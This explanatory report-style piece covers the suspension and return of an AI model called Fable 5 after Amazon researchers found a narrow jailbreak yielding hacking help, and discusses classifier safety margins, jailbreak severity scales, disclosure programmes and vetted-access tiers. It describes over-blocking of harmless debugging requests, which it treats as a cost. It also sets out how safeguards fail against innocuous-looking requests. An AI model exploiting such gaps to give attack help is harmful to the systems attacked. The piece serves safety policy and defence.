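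Anthropic then gave weaker models the same work. It reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and that all eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts each model had or whether testers directed it to the faulty code. Flaws are much easier to find when someone has said where to look, so the test is better evidence that weaker models could reproduce the results than that they would have found the flaws unprompted.

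Outsiders have confirmed part of Anthropic's account. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking questions that ordinary defenders would ask. She called the government's response "way out of line" with the report's contents. Anthropic gave her the report, but she built Microsoft's first bug bounty programme and has a professional reputation to protect. Amazon told Axios that governments often ask it for advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

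Anthropic also says that CAISI researchers examined both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong", though this is Anthropic's summary of their opinion. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak when it tested Fable 5 in the summer, as *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports, but Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards by then. Anthropic's defence rests mostly on the comparison with weaker models, which remains the company's own work.

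### The safety margin

Fable 5 relies heavily on classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers. Few requests about hacking are clearly dangerous or clearly harmless, so Anthropic sorts them into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, penetration testing, security assessments of industrial controls | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
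| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and it calls these the safety margin. A minor jailbreak may therefore unblock something in the margin without giving access to the model's dangerous abilities. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model, and says that Amazon's finding falls within it.

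The margin works only on requests that look at least slightly suspicious. The dismissed waterworks technician would trigger the classifiers if he asked how to disable a pump station, but if he asked for help debugging a controller, his request would be the same as an honest repairer's.

Anthropic, working with the government, trained a new classifier to close the gap and says it blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Like the zero that OpenAI reported after repairing GPT-5.6 Sol, this is a static result against a known attack. The repair took less than three weeks, within the month that AISI's example safety case allows. But the safety case assumes that people can keep using the model during the repair, and Fable 5 was unavailable to everyone.

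The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and Anthropic has not said how many. Users had already complained before the suspension that Fable 5 was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. When a request is blocked, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead, which reduces the inconvenience.

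But over-blocking also harms security. Most people who ask an AI model to check code for flaws want to fix them, and attackers may still be able to use any flaw they miss. A wider margin therefore helps prevent misuse of Fable 5 but hinders people who defend against other attacks. Anthropic also accepted less privacy for Fable 5 customers, requiring them to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks.

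### Whether every bypass is a danger

Officials told Axios that the government's position was that if a model can find and exploit flaws that almost no human expert could, any way past its safeguards is dangerous, even if the first people to use it got nothing important. Amazon's researchers had no reason to build a weapon, and they produced their report within three days of the release, so what they demonstrated may be the least that someone could achieve with the technique. Officials had very little time to find out whether the bypass went further. They could reverse a suspension, as they eventually did, but could not undo an attack on a bank or a hospital.

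Anthropic judges a jailbreak by what the attacker gains from it. An attacker who gets exploit code out of Fable 5 gains nothing if Haiku 4.5 can write the same code. This is the usual meaning of uplift, and it avoids treating every rude or trivial output as an emergency. Anthropic also argues that all safeguards in the industry are vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so a rule that recalled a model whenever someone found one would essentially stop every leading company from releasing models.

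The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic was judging the harm that this bypass made possible, while officials also worried about what it implied about the other safeguards. How much a narrow bypass implies about them depends on how often testers find such bypasses in well-protected models.

Suppose officials had thought there was a 5 per cent chance that Fable 5's safeguards were weak enough for somebody to find a universal jailbreak soon, and that a team like Amazon's would find a narrow jailbreak in nine out of ten weak systems. If the team would also find one in six out of ten strong systems, the report should raise the 5 per cent only to about 7. If it would find one in only one out of ten strong systems, the report should raise it to about 32 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters whether narrow jailbreaks are as common as Anthropic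 says.

The published evidence supports Anthropic on both points, though not conclusively. Moussouris's reading suggests that the bypass gave access to ordinary defensive work. According to Anthropic, the government, the AI Security Institute and other testers spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards before the release and found no universal jailbreak. If this evidence holds, officials had good reason to demand urgent tests and perhaps a short pause, but only a weak reason to aim an order at foreigners, since the bypass was no more useful to them than to anyone else.

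Anthropic's position allows the risk creep described earlier, because what existing tools can do keeps changing. The government's fixed bar at the level of Mythos avoids this problem, but the bar will become outdated when ordinary models reach that level.

### Anthropic's draft severity scale

After the suspension, Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners on a common way to rate jailbreaks. Its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores. The table applies the axes to Amazon's finding, using Anthropic's and Moussouris's descriptions of it, so the placements are approximate.

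| Axis | What it measures | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Zero, if weaker models can do the same work |
| Breadth | How many different targets or tasks the technique works on | Fairly low: several vulnerabilities, but mostly one kind of task |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Fairly high: a simple request, though it produced only one exploit |
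| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Disputable: easy to think of, but Amazon kept the details private |

A finding that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0 whatever its scores on the other three axes, so on Anthropic's evidence this finding is CJS-0. The scale therefore incorporates Anthropic's position in the dispute. An assessor who thought the weaker models had needed hints might give the finding a point for capability gain. The scores on the other axes would then count, and the total would set a minimum for the final rating.

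Assessors may raise a rating above that minimum. Anthropic's examples of reasons to do so include a single output that is severe enough by itself, a flaw that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with others. The list is open-ended, but it does not include the officials' worry that a small bypass of a very capable model may be a sign of worse to come. If the two sides had had such a scale in June, they might still have disagreed, but they could have focused on whether existing tools could do what Fable 5 had done, which testers can check in a few days.

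The discoverability axis also rests on a questionable assumption about attackers. A technique scores zero if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. The reporter's silence stops the technique from spreading through that person, but others can still find it independently. Anthropic partly addresses this by giving the top score to any technique so easy to find that it might as well be public. Amazon's simple request seems to qualify for both scores, and an assessor who followed Kerckhoffs's principle would choose the higher one.

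Anthropic illustrates the changing baseline with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and got it to find the flaw before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have been rated serious. Today the same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A rating can fall quickly even without such publicity, because open models trail closed ones by only a few months on hacking tasks. A jailbreak that Anthropic rated high in June could be useless to attackers by the new year even if the company never fixed it, so a falling score is not evidence of better safeguards.

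### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of its framework, again only for hacking. It scores jailbreaks from 0 to 3 on each of four factors, which are close to Anthropic's: capability gain, the scope of the capability, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. Like Anthropic, the Forum measures capability gain against whatever tools exist at the time. The framework weighs severity together with likelihood. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws.

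The two scales differ mainly in how much capability gain limits the final rating. In Anthropic's draft, a zero for capability gain overrides the other three scores, but any higher score is added to them. A jailbreak that helps attackers only slightly but is broad, easy and public could therefore total as much as a secret one that gives expert-level help on a few tasks. The Forum uses capability gain to set both a minimum and a maximum rating. That should keep a nearly harmless but popular jailbreak from being rated an emergency, and a very powerful one from being rated trivial because it is hard to use. It also makes the rating depend even more on measuring capability gain accurately.

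Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that no company will ever eliminate jailbreaks, so organisations need a common standard for deciding which to fix first. The comparison with software has limits, because a jailbreak's value to an attacker depends on what every other available model can do, whereas a browser flaw does much the same damage whatever other browsers can do.

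The Forum plans to try its framework on different jailbreaks and is accepting comments until 21 December 2026, Business Standard reports. Neither scale covers jailbreaks that help with chemical or biological weapons. Comparing those jailbreaks with existing tools would be harder, because testers can run an exploit against a copy of the software in an afternoon but can't safely build a pathogen to check whether the instructions work.

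### Reporting a jailbreak

Companies can rate only the jailbreaks that somebody reports to them. Amazon's finding was handled haphazardly. Officials heard about it in telephone calls, and Anthropic says the resulting letter didn't explain the concern. Anthropic has since set up a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where anyone can submit jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking. It says it is also creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, and it promises to start introducing countermeasures to the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity.

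Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider the HackerOne programme much more open than usual. Researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement, may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other companies about the same jailbreak. But the programme pays nothing and covers only hacking. Anthropic's programme for weapons-related jailbreaks requires participants to get the company's consent before disclosing a jailbreak, even a resolved one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because Fable 5 had been suspended over hacking.

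Confidentiality is useful because attackers can use a published jailbreak until the company blocks it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep harmful outputs and full prompts secret, but let researchers notify governments and other affected companies at once and describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a set period. The existing agreements don't make clear whether a researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may tell more than one of them, though an attacker could use it on all of them.

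Another problem is that companies rate jailbreaks of their own models. A company that promotes its safeguards has a reason to rate a successful jailbreak as minor, and Anthropic's claim that Amazon's finding exposed no special abilities is such a self-assessment, whether or not it is correct. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish their criteria and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. They model their proposed independent body for collecting reports on the CERT Coordination Center, which has passed reports of software flaws to the affected companies since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into the same process, though the tool still depends on AI companies choosing to respond.

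Unpaid programmes rely on the goodwill of people who find jailbreaks. Many security researchers would report a dangerous one for nothing, but anyone tempted to sell it on a black market would earn nothing by reporting it instead. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may sell. Rewards won't persuade someone who wants to use a jailbreak in an attack, but they can reduce the number of people willing to supply one to an attacker.

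### Access for vetted users

A classifier that blocks exploit writing for the public also blocks it for professional testers. Anthropic says legitimate and harmful requests in its high-risk category differ in who is doing the work and with whose permission, which a classifier can't learn from the wording. Companies therefore offer trusted access to vetted users. Anthropic provides Mythos 5 through Glasswing, and OpenAI runs a programme called Daybreak.

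OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that screen hacking requests. Daybreak Red gives them specialised models, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and to find and exploit flaws better. OpenAI measured how often each version carried out advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits:

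| Version | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with all safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialised model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests because the model's training still made it refuse them. Someone who stole a Blue account would have to jailbreak the model to get this kind of help, but wouldn't face the filters. Someone with a Red account would hardly need a jailbreak, so that tier's protection depends almost entirely on who gets in and what OpenAI notices afterwards.

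OpenAI controls access through identity checks, account security, monitoring, restrictions on use and legal attestations. An attestation deters people with a business to lose, but a determined attacker can sign one as easily as the waterworks technician ticked his box. Identity checks are harder to defeat, and they would have complicated the 2025 espionage campaign, whose operators only had to claim that they worked for security firms. But the checks don't reveal what a customer intends to do. A state could set up a genuine security company as cover, much as the Soviet Union used Biopreparat, and an honest employee can later decide to do harm, as the Germanwings co-pilot did. Since 1 September 2026 OpenAI has required individual Daybreak accounts to use hardware security keys, physical devices that make a stolen password useless by itself but don't prevent misuse by the account's owner.

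Vetting also makes monitoring more practical. Among a thousand vetted customers, the hypothetical monitor described earlier would wrongly flag about ten people instead of 10,000, so investigators could look into each one. They could also ask a customer to show written permission from the organisation whose systems it was testing, which would be impractical with the general public.

The disadvantage is that defenders outside the programme get the more restricted model. The first organisations to regain Mythos 5 were all American, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners when Fable 5 returned. A European power company could use Fable 5 again in July, but its security staff would still be subject to the wider safety margin when testing their own control systems.
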